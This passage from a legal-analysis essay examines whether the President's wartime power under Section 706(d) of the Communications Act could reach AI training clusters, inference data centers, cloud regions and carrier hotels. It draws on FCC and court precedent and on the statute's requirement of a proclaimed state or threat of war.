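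The Supreme Court reversed. It quoted the definition of wire communication, including the part about incidental facilities and services, and wrote that "these very general terms amply suffice to reach" what the cable companies did. It acknowledged that Congress could not have foreseen cable television in 1934, but thought Congress had given the FCC broad authority because communication technology was changing quickly. It also treated the cable systems as interstate even when they carried a station from their own state, since much of the programming came from elsewhere.

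After *Southwestern Cable*, arguing that nobody in 1934 or 1942 had heard of AI would not help a developer much. The developer also could not rely heavily on the FCC's past reluctance to regulate. In 1959 the FCC said that it did not intend to regulate cable systems and asked Congress for a new law, which Congress did not pass. The Court did not treat this history as evidence against the FCC's authority. The Court also gave little weight to one Congress's views on a statute that an earlier Congress passed. That is a reason to discount the Senate committee's 2010 statement that Section 706 lets a President shut down a network.

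But the case is less relevant to computers than its broad language suggests. The cable companies did not dispute that they were engaged in wire communication, so the Court did not need to define the term's limits. Their entire business was also carrying signals to customers with very little change, whereas an AI data center produces output that differs from its input.

No provision of the Act mentioned cable television, so the FCC relied on ancillary jurisdiction, a power to regulate things that Congress did not specifically assign to it. The Court allowed this only where it was "reasonably ancillary" to the FCC's existing duties, in this case over broadcasting. Later courts turned the decision into a two-part test. The subject must be communication by wire or radio, and the regulation must help the FCC carry out a task that Congress gave it.

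Only the part about wire or radio communication applies to subsection (d). The President does not need to show that closing a facility would help the FCC do its job, because Congress gave the President that power directly. A case therefore helps an AI developer a great deal if the FCC lost because the subject was not communication, but not necessarily if it lost because it had no related duty.

### Equipment that has stopped receiving

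A more helpful case is *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al* (2005), which the FCC lost in the D.C. Circuit. Television was switching from analog to digital broadcasting, and film studios and broadcasters worried that viewers would copy digital programs and spread them over the internet. In 2003 the FCC ordered that digital receivers made from July 2005 onward recognize a "broadcast flag", code inside the broadcast that limited what the receiver could do with the program afterwards. Nine organizations representing libraries and others sued. One librarian explained that her university put short clips from a Spanish-language program online for students, which the rule would probably have prevented.

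The FCC defended the rule with something close to the broad reading. It argued that a television set is apparatus that receives communications, and that the definition covers both apparatus and receipt. The agency's lawyers said the definition covered all the equipment "associated with the overall circuit of messages sent and received".

The court called this reading "completely implausible". The statute covers apparatus "incidental to" transmission, a category the judges thought much narrower than apparatus associated with transmission. The flag took effect only after the broadcast had arrived. The court held that the FCC's general authority reaches receiving equipment at most "while those apparatus are engaged in communication". It quoted the Supreme Court's remark that Congress does not hide elephants in mouseholes, and it noted that the FCC had not claimed a broader power in more than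 70 years.

This case is the most useful one for an AI developer because the court interpreted the definition itself. In a training run, data arrives over a wire, and the chips work on it for weeks after the transmission ends. If a television set falls outside the definition once it has received its program, a training cluster arguably does too once it has received its data.

The government would argue that a data center is always "engaged in communication", so the 2005 decision does not protect it. Engineers watch a training run remotely, the cluster sends out status reports and copies of the weights, and its chips exchange signals throughout. But the court considered what the rule controlled as well as whether the device was connected to anything. The flag controlled what a receiver did with material it already had. An order to stop training would likewise control what the cluster did with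 data it already had, even if other messages were passing through the building at the time.

Subsection (d) allows the President to close a facility, and closing a data center stops both its communications and its computing. The government could argue that it was regulating the communications and that stopping an AI training run was a side effect. A judge might find that argument artificial if officials had announced that the training run was their reason for acting.

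The 2005 opinion also relied on a 1972 Seventh Circuit case about the Sears Tower in Chicago, then under construction. A citizens' group had asked the court to make the FCC act against the skyscraper because it would cause ghost images on television sets across the area. The group argued that the FCC could regulate anything that substantially affected communications. The court rejected this argument because it would have given the FCC authority over a wide range of activities that involved no transmission.

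Under the Seventh Circuit's reasoning in the Sears Tower case, harming a network does not make the source of the harm a communications facility. That reasoning would apply to an AI model that attacks outside networks, even though such a model may affect communications far more than a skyscraper does and the harm might be what led the President to act. The government would have to rely on the attack traffic itself, which travels by wire, and on the equipment that sends it.

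Neither case involved the President or a war. Judges may worry less about hidden powers when Congress has expressly granted one under the heading "War powers of President". But subsection (d) uses the same defined term, and the D.C. Circuit's reading of "incidental" did not depend on who invoked it.

### Data processing and the Computer Inquiries

West argued that computers fall outside Section 706 partly because the FCC had long kept computer processing separate from communication. The history is less favorable to her than that summary suggests. This history comes from two long FCC proceedings, the Computer Inquiries, which the D.C. Circuit described in *Computer and Communications Industry Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982).

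By 1966, businesses had begun to use distant computers over telephone lines, and the FCC had to decide which parts of this to regulate. It was concerned with common carriers such as AT&T, whose rates it can control under Title II of the Communications Act. The FCC ended its first inquiry in 1971 with rules that regulated a carrier's service if the computer's purpose was to switch messages between customers, but did not regulate data processing. It classified mixed services case by case, by their main function.

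Under that test, a training cluster would clearly have counted as data processing, since that is its purpose. But within a few years, terminals and networks were doing more and more processing, and the FCC could no longer find a lasting line between processing and communication. It began a second inquiry in 1976 and replaced the old categories with "basic" and "enhanced" services. A basic service only moves the customer's information. An enhanced service also does something to that information, such as storing it or changing its form, or lets the customer interact with stored information.

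The FCC decided not to regulate enhanced services as common carriage under Title II, but it concluded that they fell within its ancillary jurisdiction under the Act because they met the definition of wire communication, as services incidental to transmission. It concluded the same about equipment on customers' premises, which by then included computer terminals as well as telephones. The FCC used this authority to make AT&T offer enhanced services and customer equipment through a separate company, so that telephone customers would not pay for AT&T's computer business.

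The D.C. Circuit approved all of this in 1982. The decision is the closest a court has come to treating computing over a network as wire communication, and it is a serious problem for any argument that processing and communication are legally separate. A cloud service that receives a customer's data over a telephone company's line, processes it and sends back a result looks very much like what the FCC called an enhanced service, and so does a chatbot.

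However, the judges focused mostly on whether the FCC had good reasons for its new rules and gave little attention to how far the definition extends. In summarizing the FCC's finding, they described enhanced services as "incidental transmissions", but the statute covers services that are incidental to a transmission. The difference matters for a data center because it is much harder to argue that the computing is incidental to the transmission than the other way around.

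The court also deferred to the FCC's expertise on a technical subject. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright* in 2024, so a court today would decide for itself what the statute means. The FCC was concerned with how a telephone monopoly's side businesses affected telephone rates, not with what an independent company did with its own computers. The court noted that regulating data processing services under Title II would have forced the FCC to confront whether it had the authority to do so, and that the agency had chosen a different course.

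The D.C. Circuit's 1982 and 2005 decisions can be reconciled by asking whether the processing happens during or after an exchange with a customer, though no court has drawn this distinction. The enhanced services in the 1982 case processed what a customer sent over the line and returned something, while the broadcast flag in the 2005 case applied after the exchange was over. If that is the distinction, inference is closer to enhanced services, and training is closer to the television receiver. A company that trains a model for itself also has no customer in the exchange, so it isn't offering anyone an enhanced service.

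### From covered equipment to a covered building

A judge who accepts that servers answering users' questions are incidental to transmission must still decide whether the data center is a "facility or station for wire communication" under subsection (d). Because the definition of wire communication includes incidental facilities, the government could argue that a building full of them automatically qualifies.

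A developer would stress the word "for". A hospital contains a telephone switchboard, which is plainly incidental to calls, but nobody would describe the hospital as a facility for wire communication. The President could close the switchboard and leave the rest of the hospital open, as with a power company's private telephone line. The comparison gets weaker as communication becomes more central to what the building does, so a data center that only answers users' requests is less like the hospital than one that only trains models.

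### Why "information service" does not settle the question

AI and cloud companies might rely on the distinction Congress added in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 between a "telecommunications service" and an "information service". The two terms roughly follow the FCC's older categories of basic and enhanced services. A telecommunications service sells the public the transmission of information the user chooses, "without change in the form or content". An information service gives customers a way to create, obtain, store, process or share information "via telecommunications". Cloud computing and chatbots closely fit the definition of an information service.

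The FCC classified broadband internet access as an information service for almost 20 years, reclassified it as a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed that decision in 2018 and restored it in 2024. The classification mattered because only telecommunications services are common carriers under Title II, and the FCC needed Title II for its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites.

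The Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* ended the cycle on January 2, 2025. The three-judge panel held that broadband providers offer only an information service, because they give customers both a line to carry data and the ability to acquire, store and use it. The FCC therefore had no authority to impose net neutrality through Title II.

The court's decision that an internet connection is an information service does not show that the connection, or a data center, cannot be wire communication. The court decided which kind of service broadband is, not whether it involves transmission by wire. The FCC definition the court quoted describes broadband as a retail service "by wire or radio", and nobody in the case had reason to dispute that. The court also explained that the Act generally favors light regulation under Title I, its general part, unless a company is a common carrier. Title I also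 contains the definition of wire communication.

The two classifications also serve different purposes. Congress uses "telecommunications service" to decide who must serve the public on fair terms. It used "wire communication" in 1934 to describe the field that the whole Act covers, and again in 1942 for the President's wartime power. The 1996 Act did not replace the older term in Section 706. An information service also works "via telecommunications" by definition, so it always involves some transmission.

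Earlier cases treated the categories the same way. When the FCC tried to stop Comcast from slowing certain file-sharing traffic, broadband was still classified as an information service. Comcast nevertheless conceded in court that its internet service was communication by wire. Comcast won in 2010 because the FCC could not connect its order to any duty Congress had given it.

The table shows that a service can fall outside common carriage and still be wire communication.

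| Service or equipment | Common carrier service under Title II? | Wire communication? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary telephone service | Yes | Yes |
| Cable television in 1968 | The FCC did not claim so | Yes, and the companies did not dispute it |
| Enhanced services in 1982 | No | Yes, in the FCC's view, which the D.C. Circuit upheld |
| Broadband | No, according to the Sixth Circuit | Yes, as Comcast conceded in 2010 |
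| Television receiver after a broadcast has ended | No | No, according to the D.C. Circuit (wire or radio) |
| AI model answering users over a network | Almost certainly not | No ruling; the 1982 decision helps the government |
| AI training for the developer's own use | No | No ruling; the 2005 decision helps the developer |

The Sixth Circuit's decision gives an AI company a good defense against common carrier rules but a poor one against Section 706. It might still help indirectly, because the judges refused to treat internet access as mere transmission, and a developer could argue that its own business is even further from transmission. But a service that offers more than transmission may still include transmission.

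### How FCC jurisdiction could enlarge the President's power

Opderbeck connected net neutrality to the war power well before the Sixth Circuit's ruling. *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* (2013) points out that many people who feared a presidential kill switch also wanted the FCC to protect an open internet. Opderbeck thought these positions were in tension because, if the Communications Act gives the FCC wide authority over the internet, the Act's emergency powers might extend just as far. Supporters of net neutrality could then have given the President powers that date from when the military controlled radio.

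The FCC's general authority and subsection (d) use the same definition of wire communication. To regulate an internet company under its general authority, the FCC has to show that the company's activity is communication by wire or radio. If a court agrees, a later President can cite the ruling as evidence that the same activity is wire communication under subsection (d). For example, a ruling the FCC sought only to stop a provider from blocking websites could later support closing the provider's network.

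Opderbeck suggested only that the President might have such a power. He thought Congress should define and limit the emergency powers, taking into account which layer of the network a measure affected and what kind of measure it was. That approach would suit AI well, because it would separate the fiber that carries data from the software and computers that use it.

The argument is strong for networks and weaker for data centers. The FCC's net neutrality rules applied to companies that connect people to the internet. They protected websites and online services, which the FCC mostly did not regulate. A ruling that Comcast's lines are wire communication therefore gives a court little help in deciding whether an AI data center is too.

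The President's power under subsection (d) does not necessarily shrink when the FCC loses in court. The power to suspend or amend FCC rules depends on there being rules to change, but the power to close a facility does not. The FCC lost the Comcast case because it had no related duty, and a President acting under subsection (d) would not need one.

### What the FCC has said about AI

If the FCC had declared that AI models or data centers were wire communication, the government could use that declaration as Opderbeck described. In 2025 the agency began to claim a role in AI, but on narrower grounds.

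The question arose from the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws. In July, *FCC Reviewing State AI Laws Under White House Plan* (Neenan, 2025) reported that the White House's AI Action Plan had told the FCC to check whether such laws interfered with the agency's work under the Communications Act. By September, FCC chairman Brendan Carr was saying that the agency might block "heavy handed" state rules, though experts quoted in Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) doubted that it could.

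The FCC then raised the question in two proceedings about building communications networks, and the legal blog Regulatory Oversight reproduced the passages. In the inquiry about wired networks, the FCC noted in a single sentence that AI was starting to "play a bigger role in the provision of communications services" and asked whether state AI laws were preventing companies from providing telecommunications services. In the proposal on wireless networks, the FCC raised a similar concern about wireless companies that use AI and invited the public to suggest legal theories that would give it authority.

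An agency confident of its authority would not normally ask the public for the legal theory behind it. More importantly, the FCC suggested that laws about AI might get in the way of telephone and internet companies, not that AI is itself a form of communication. This is close to the argument that failed in the Sears Tower case, where the building affected communications without being part of them. Here, however, Congress has separately given the FCC some power over state laws that block telecommunications services.

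In December 2025 Carr went further, announcing that the FCC would start a proceeding on a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). Such a standard would apply directly to AI developers, so the FCC would need to claim much broader authority than it had claimed for the network proceedings. If it argued that models are wire communication because people use them over the internet, it would adopt part of the broad reading.

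Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia told the FCC in a December 17, 2025 filing that its question about AI laws went far beyond its authority (State attorneys general, 2025). Two of the attorneys general were Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026). Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, called the FCC's authority "very dubious" and said that the Communications Act did not address artificial intelligence, FedScoop reported.

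Gomez's point about the text is weaker than it sounds, since the Act did not address cable television in 1968 either. But a President could cite little from the FCC's later record. At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) surveyed a year of federal efforts against state AI laws. It listed the main ones as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission, which deals with consumer protection.

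The FCC does regulate computers in another way. Werbach observed in *The Federal Computer Commission* that its rules "touch every personal computer ever made". Many of those rules exist because electronic equipment emits radio waves that can interfere with other devices, a problem Congress gave the FCC specific powers to address. They do not show that a computer is a facility for wire communication. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit cited one of these specific powers against the FCC, reasoning that Congress would not have needed to grant it if the agency's general authority already covered such equipment.

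### The wider definitions in the emergency rules

The executive branch uses broader terms for communications emergencies than the Act does. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which holds the President's delegated powers under Section 706, has emergency telecommunications rules in Title 47 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They define telecommunications to include the transmission, emission or reception of signals or "intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic systems. They also count private equipment and facilities among the country's telecommunications resources.

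An agency cannot expand a statute by defining its own terms more broadly. An official could easily conclude from these rules that a large data center is a telecommunications resource. That may be reasonable for planning, since the government needs to know what equipment exists and who owns it. But an order to close a data center would have to satisfy the words Congress used in subsection (d), which do not include "resources". Roosevelt was more careful in 1942, when he adopted the Communications Act's definitions for his order on wires.

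## Which AI installations could be a facility for wire communication

Subsection (d) fits some kinds of AI installations much better than others. The table gives a likely answer for six of them, inferred from the statute's words. The confidence levels concern what those words mean, not how a judge might rule during a war.

| Installation | Would subsection (d) cover it? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
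| Training cluster on one site, with almost no outside traffic | Probably not | Fairly high |
| One training run across distant sites | The fiber, yes; the computing halls, probably not | High for the fiber, moderate for the halls |
| Data center serving a chatbot or API | Close, leaning no | Low |
| Cloud region hosting email, calls and AI work | Probably, for buildings that do much of the communication work | Low to moderate |
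| Carrier hotel or internet exchange with AI racks inside | The building, yes; the AI racks on their own, probably not | High for the building, moderate for the racks |
| A company's own on-site servers | No | High |

### What the word "for" requires

Subsection (d) covers a facility "for" wire communication. A developer would argue that this word limits the subsection to buildings whose purpose is communication. The government would want a reading that covers any building people use to communicate, whatever else they do there.

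The rest of the Act mostly helps the developer, because Congress chose broader words when it wanted a wider reach. govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications* shows that Section 152 has referred since 1934 to facilities "for or in connection with" a carrier's service within one state. In 1937, Congress defined a ship as any watercraft "used or capable of being used" for transport on water. Congress had both of these broader formulas available in 1942 and used neither. Subsection (c), right next to (d), covers devices "capable of emitting" radiation, but Congress wrote that phrase in 1951, so it is weaker evidence of what "for" meant in 1942.

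The government's best reply relies on the word "station". The Act defines a station as one "equipped to engage in radio communication", which depends on equipment, not purpose. A cargo ship's radio room qualifies even though the ship exists to carry cargo. Subsection (d) mentions a "station" for wire communication alongside a "facility", so by analogy any place equipped to send messages by wire might be covered. The analogy is limited, however, because the station on a cargo ship is only the radio installation, and a power to close it does not extend to the rest of the ship.

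A facility "for" wire communication can also serve other purposes. A telegraph office that also sold money orders would still have qualified. The most sensible reading is that communication must be one of the facility's main purposes. That reading excludes the ship, but leaves a real dispute about whether AI sites that depend on a network without selling network service qualify.

### Whether the same reading would cover a bank or a hospital

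If any building whose machines send signals to one another by wire is a facility for wire communication, the President could close nearly every office, school and factory in the country after proclaiming a threat of war. The President could also close a bank's data center, which receives payment orders from other states by wire and sends back confirmations, or a hospital, whose computers pass records between wards and exchange claims with distant insurers.

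The government might try a narrower test, under which a facility is one "for wire communication" only if it cannot do its job without its outside lines. A training cluster with its data on site would not be covered, and neither would the hospital's record servers, which can still reach the wards over cables inside the building. A chatbot's servers would be covered, because their users reach them over outside lines. But so would the bank's payment servers, airline reservation systems and online shops.

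A court could avoid this by asking whether the facility carries messages between people or offices. Telephone exchanges and email servers do, as did the private company wires that the House committee had in mind in 1941. A bank's computers mostly don't, because the customer is dealing with the bank itself. Chatbots fail this test for the same reason, since the user's question goes only to the machine.

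The government could argue that a war power should be broad, and that requiring a proclamation and a finding of necessity protects banks and hospitals well enough. This argument has some merit, but in 1942 the President could have closed a bank's private telegraph line without closing the bank.

The most serious problem with any argument that computing as such is wire communication is the lack of a textual reason to include an AI data center and leave out a bank. Nothing in subsection (d) depends on a computer's size, how dangerous it is or whether it runs AI. A judge who accepts the broad reading for a chatbot would have trouble explaining why it does not cover other computers too.

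### A training cluster on one site

A large AI cluster has far more elaborate wiring than an ordinary office. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the company's Fairwater AI sites, where each rack holds up to 72 chips (GPUs) and a single network can join hundreds of thousands of chips. Chips in different racks can exchange data at 800 gigabits per second, 80 times the speed of a 10-gigabit business internet connection. Microsoft built the sites with two stories to keep the cables short.

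The biggest clusters do not fit in one building. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes how Meta connects several neighboring buildings into one network. A signal between chips in different buildings takes 30 times as long as one between chips in the same rack. Meta therefore keeps each working copy of the model inside one building or zone. About every 20 seconds, the copies exchange proposed adjustments to the model's weights, called gradients, then add them up and apply the total.

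These details give the government a better argument on "points of origin and reception" than the mere fact that chips signal to each other. Both companies connect their racks with versions of Ethernet, the technology used in ordinary office networks, and every Ethernet message carries the addresses of its sender and recipient. The statute also sets no minimum distance between the two points, and even a call from a hotel room to the front desk has both. The argument is strongest for cables between buildings and weakest inside a rack, where the chips share memory and work much like parts of one computer.

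The developer would argue that the purpose of the exchange is closer to calculation than to correspondence. When the chips add up their gradients, each ends up with a total to which all of them contributed, and no chip needs any particular message from another. Microsoft describes its racks as working together "as a single supercomputer", and the developer could cite this to argue that a single machine would not ordinarily be said to contain both a point of origin and a point of reception.

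The dispute over chips is unlikely to decide the case. Even if the gradient exchange is wire communication, the government must still show that a building that exists to train a model is a facility for such communication, and that Section 706 reaches signals that stay within one state.

The government would have to win on all three issues, the chips, the building's purpose and the interstate limit, so a sealed cluster is probably outside subsection (d). The main doubt is whether a given cluster is in fact sealed, because few real clusters are.

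### One training run across distant sites

Developers have normally trained large models at one site, but Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reported that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centers, and the links between sites vary greatly.

- Microsoft has joined its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts at roughly 700 miles and five states apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives the length of fiber deployed for the network as 120,000 miles.
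- WhiteFibre sells a cluster spread over two data centers 83 kilometers apart. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, it runs on 12 strands of dark fiber, meaning fiber that the customer lights with its own equipment.
- Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, as Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, described. Existing internet connections between data centers can roughly manage that.

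Much larger runs look feasible too. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* modeled a run over 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometer network. Each link would carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The sites could then synchronize in a quarter of a second after about five seconds of computing. Epoch AI still expected developers to prefer big single campuses until those campuses ran out of power.

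Subsection (d) almost certainly covers the fiber and the equipment that sends and receives the light at each end. The fiber carries signals between two places and has no other use, and the equipment is plainly incidental to that transmission.

The government would then argue that the computing halls belong to the same facility as the fiber. Microsoft describes the sites as supporting one job, and if one part of the network slows down, chips elsewhere sit idle. On this view, the halls and the fiber form one machine whose parts communicate across five states.

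However, it would be strange to describe a project as a facility for wire communication when nearly all the money is spent on something else. Epoch AI estimated that the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, even excluding the chips.

Newer training methods also make the link less important. In the method behind Google DeepMind's test, each site trains its own copy of the model and sends pieces of it to a central synchronizer, which merges whatever has arrived. The synchronizer does not wait for every site, so the others keep training if one drops out (*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026). Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated a related method and found no clear harm when each site missed 2 percent of the exchanges. That simulation used a tiny model, so the 2 percent figure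 may not hold for a large one. Still, it is hard to describe a site as a place for sending messages if it can miss some of them and keep computing.

Some equipment will be difficult to classify. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) proposes putting programmable chips in the network to add up model updates as they pass through. Such a device computes and transmits in one operation, but it would probably count as part of the line because it handles traffic on the way from one site to another. The central synchronizer is a harder case. It constantly receives and sends data, but the data it sends is a new version of the model that it has computed.

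### The limit to interstate and foreign communication

The link between Wisconsin and Atlanta easily meets the Act's requirement of interstate or foreign communication. A training run across several countries would involve foreign communication, and at least one developer has already trained a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents.

For shorter links, the answer depends on whether the cable crosses a state line, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the installation is. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) used simulations to estimate that the best distance between two linked clusters is 10 to 100 kilometers, which will often keep both in one state. But SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* describes Google sites about 15 miles apart around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska. A cable between those two cities crosses a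 state line, though a much longer cable could stay within Texas.

The government has three ways around the limit. The first is the text of Section 706. Subsection (b) protects "interstate or foreign communication", but subsection (d) refers to "any facility or station" without repeating that restriction. The omission gives the government only modest support, because Section 152 governs the whole Act and Congress had no need to repeat the restriction.

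The government has a better argument, which is that Section 152 also applies the Act to "all persons engaged" in interstate communication. A company that runs a national chatbot is arguably such a person, and the government could say that this brings the company's other facilities under the Act. The developer would answer that the Act applies to the company only to the extent that it is communicating across state lines. Section 152 expressly leaves most intrastate service to the states, but only when a carrier provides it, and an AI developer usually isn't a carrier.

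Third, many of the independent telephone companies that the 1941 committee mentioned must have been small local exchanges that reached other states only through another company's long-distance lines. If Congress meant to include those, a data center with a working connection to the national network is unlikely to be exempt just because most of its signals are local. The limit would then exempt only a cluster whose data, staff and results all stay in one state.

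### A data center that serves a chatbot or an API

Questions and answers travel between users and the site, often across state lines, so the disputes over chips and the interstate limit hardly matter here. The D.C. Circuit's 1982 decision on enhanced services also supports the government's position.

The Act's later definitions also help the government somewhat. In 2010 Congress defined an "electronic messaging service" as one that carries text messages "between individuals". The definition of wire communication has no such limit, so a message from a person to a machine can count. The purpose argument is also stronger for inference than for training, because a company builds an inference site to exchange text with people outside it, and the site is idle without a connection.

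The developer would reply that the network carries the question and the answer, but the customer pays for the answer itself, which the chips produce. Research on splitting inference between distant sites gives a sense of the relative roles of the network and the chips. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) modeled a 70-billion-parameter model split between sites 1,000 kilometers apart, where one site processes the user's prompt and sends intermediate results to another, which generates the reply. On a shared 10-gigabit line, the first word took 9.75 seconds to appear and the chips were busy only 12 percent of the time. A 400-gigabit line cut the wait to 1.38 seconds and kept the chips busy 84 percent of the time.

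So the network can matter a great deal. But for a very long prompt on the faster line, computing took about 37 of the 44 seconds before the first word, and moving data took only 7. This design also puts an unusually heavy load on the network. When the whole model runs in one place, the only outside traffic is the prompt and the reply, which are small.

Neither side is wrong about the technology, so the comparison with a bank's payment center matters a great deal. An inference site is a facility for wire communication in about the same sense as the payment center is. A judge reluctant to include the bank would probably exclude the inference site too. A judge who gave more weight to the 1982 decision, and to the fact that the site does little besides exchange text, could reasonably include it. The statutory text slightly favors excluding the building as a whole, but not by enough to justify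 much confidence. The case for covering the routers and switches that connect the site to the outside is much stronger.

### A cloud region with email, calls and AI work

A cloud region is a group of data centers that a provider offers to customers as one location. Microsoft contrasts its AI sites with these older data centers, which run "millions of separate applications for multiple customers", including websites, email and business software. AI training or inference may take place in the same buildings as those applications.

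Some of that work is communication in the ordinary sense. An email server receives, stores and forwards messages, which closely matches the "receipt, forwarding, and delivery" that the definition of wire communication gives as examples. Internet calls and video meetings match just as closely. In 2010 Congress brought both into the Communications Act, along with text messaging, as "advanced communications services". A building that handles email and calls for millions of people does much of what a telephone exchange and a telegraph office did in 1942. These services carry messages between people, so the bank problem does not arise.

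The provider's best defense is that communication is only one of many uses of its servers. The same server may run a payroll system in the morning and video calls in the afternoon, so no particular part of the building is "for" communication. If a small share of email were enough, hosting a mail server would bring everything else in the building under Section 706. A region may also consist of many separate buildings, and subsection (d) refers to a facility, not to everything a company operates in northern Virginia.

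These objections limit the government's argument more than they defeat it. A building probably qualifies if email, calls and messaging make up a large part of its work, and probably doesn't if they are a minor part, but the statute gives no percentage. The result is somewhat arbitrary for an AI developer renting chips in a qualifying building. An order closing the building would stop the developer's training run, even though the run is no more like communication than it would be in the developer's own building.

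### Carrier hotels and internet exchanges

A carrier hotel is a building where many telephone and internet companies install equipment to connect to one another. An internet exchange is a set of switches, often inside a carrier hotel, where networks exchange traffic. One of the best known carrier hotels, 60 Hudson Street in Manhattan, was Western Union's headquarters when Congress added the wire power in 1942. The building was then about as clear an example of a facility for wire communication as any, and its main use is similar today, although its equipment has changed more.

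Commentators mostly agree that this power reaches networks, even when they disagree about whether the President should have it. Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat* lists "telephone and internet networks" as examples of what subsection (d) covers. The Office of Rep. Eshoo's *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a summary of a bill to restrict the power, warns that a President could order internet providers to stop operating indefinitely. Neither mentions computing. The statute depends on what a facility is for, not on who owns it, so it could still reach a carrier hotel whose landlord only rents out space.

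The AI racks inside differ from the buildings themselves. Companies put servers there to be close to users and to the networks that serve them. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* calculated that a service splitting its work between sites cannot meet a 40-millisecond target beyond about one metropolitan area, whatever the bandwidth.

If the President closed the whole building, the AI racks would shut down with everything else. An order aimed only at the racks would be harder to defend. Subsection (d) allows the removal of "its apparatus and equipment", where "its" refers to the communications facility. A tenant's AI server is in the building but is not obviously part of that facility, just as a newsstand in Western Union's lobby was not telegraph equipment. The government could answer that a server placed there for its connections is more closely tied to the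 network than a newsstand is. That is true, but the argument still depends on the unresolved question about inference.

This installation will rarely matter for the largest training runs. Each rack at Microsoft's Fairwater sites draws about 140 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips in racks of 72 would need around 190 megawatts, far more power than an old city building is likely to have.

### A company's own servers

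Many companies run AI on their own machines, for example by downloading a model with public weights and installing it in a server room. Employees send it prompts over the office network, and those prompts may never leave the building.

The government could point to the Act's definition of "customer premises equipment", which covers equipment used on the premises of anyone other than a carrier "to originate, route, or terminate telecommunications". The FCC counted such equipment as wire communication in its second Computer Inquiry. A server that receives a question from a branch office in another state and replies arguably terminates one transmission and originates another.

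But Congress called these things equipment, while subsection (d) requires a facility or station. If a server that sometimes answers a remote request turned its room into a facility for wire communication, nearly every business in the country would have one. Subsection (d) can fairly be read to reach a company's switchboard or private line, but not its AI server. The objection about banks and hospitals applies more directly here than in the other five cases, because the server room is often in a bank or a hospital.

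### Why cloud hosting is more exposed than training

Cloud hosting is the most likely of the three main activities to fall under Section 706, because a general cloud building may carry email and calls that fit the statute however AI is classified. Inference is the next most likely because it depends on constant exchanges with people outside the building, but so does online banking, and a court would need some way to distinguish the two. Training is the least likely, even when it spans several sites, because the government can apply the statute to the fiber connecting them without showing that the data halls are part of the same facility.

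A President worried about a dangerous model might most want to stop its training run, but that is the hardest use to fit within subsection (d). A developer can make it harder still by keeping the run in a building used for nothing else. The industry is already moving that way for engineering reasons. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* notes that Microsoft built the network between its AI sites for AI work and does not share it with general cloud traffic.

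Few large sites do only one thing, however. Microsoft designed Fairwater both to train models and to run them for customers, and it can shift chips between the two uses. If "for" refers to what a facility was designed to do, serving users is part of Fairwater's purpose even when every chip is being used for training. If "for" refers to what the machines are doing when the order arrives, the developer's position is strongest during a training run.

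## The proclamation of a state or threat of war

The President can use subsection (d) to close a facility only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States". This requirement applies even to a carrier hotel, which fits the words "facility or station for wire communication" about as well as any building can. For some AI emergencies, including those that start inside an American company, the requirement may be harder to meet than the definition of a facility.

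### What the President must proclaim and find

Only the President can issue the proclamation. A declaration of war by Congress would make it easy to justify but would not replace it.

Subsection (d) does not require Congress to declare war. It refers to a "state" of war, and the United States fought in Korea and Vietnam without a declaration. The word "threat" extends the power to the period before any fighting. Subsections (a) and (b) are narrower and apply only during a war in which the United States is engaged.

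Subsection (d) also requires that the war or threat of war involve the United States. If two other countries fight and the United States stays out, the President can use subsection (c) to preserve American neutrality, but (d) has no neutrality provision. To use (d), the President would have to proclaim that the foreign war threatened to draw in the United States.

Besides issuing the proclamation, the President must deem the action "necessary in the interest of the national security and defense" before closing anything. Subsection (c) and the 1918 resolution both use "security or defense" instead. A developer could argue that "and" requires a closure to serve military defense as well as security in general, which would rule out closing a data center merely because a commercial product is dangerous. This argument is weak because "if he deems it necessary" leaves the judgment to the President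 either way.

### Why an ordinary national emergency is not enough

Under Section 706, a national emergency can trigger the radio power in subsection (c) but not the power over wire facilities in subsection (d), which requires a state or threat of war. A common mistake is to apply the emergency trigger to both. The executive branch's own rules keep them separate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 201—Executive Policy* (1990) lists all the triggers for the radio power but only war or threat of war for the wire power.

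The same rules are less helpful on what counts as a war. They define a "wartime emergency" as an event that permits the President to use the war powers in Section 706, a definition that Matthew Conaty's commentary for CERL rightly calls circular.

A President who declared a national emergency over AI therefore could not use that declaration to close a data center under (d). A proclamation of a threat of war satisfies both (c) and (d), so a President who can honestly issue one has little reason to rely on a lesser emergency.

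### The National Emergencies Act

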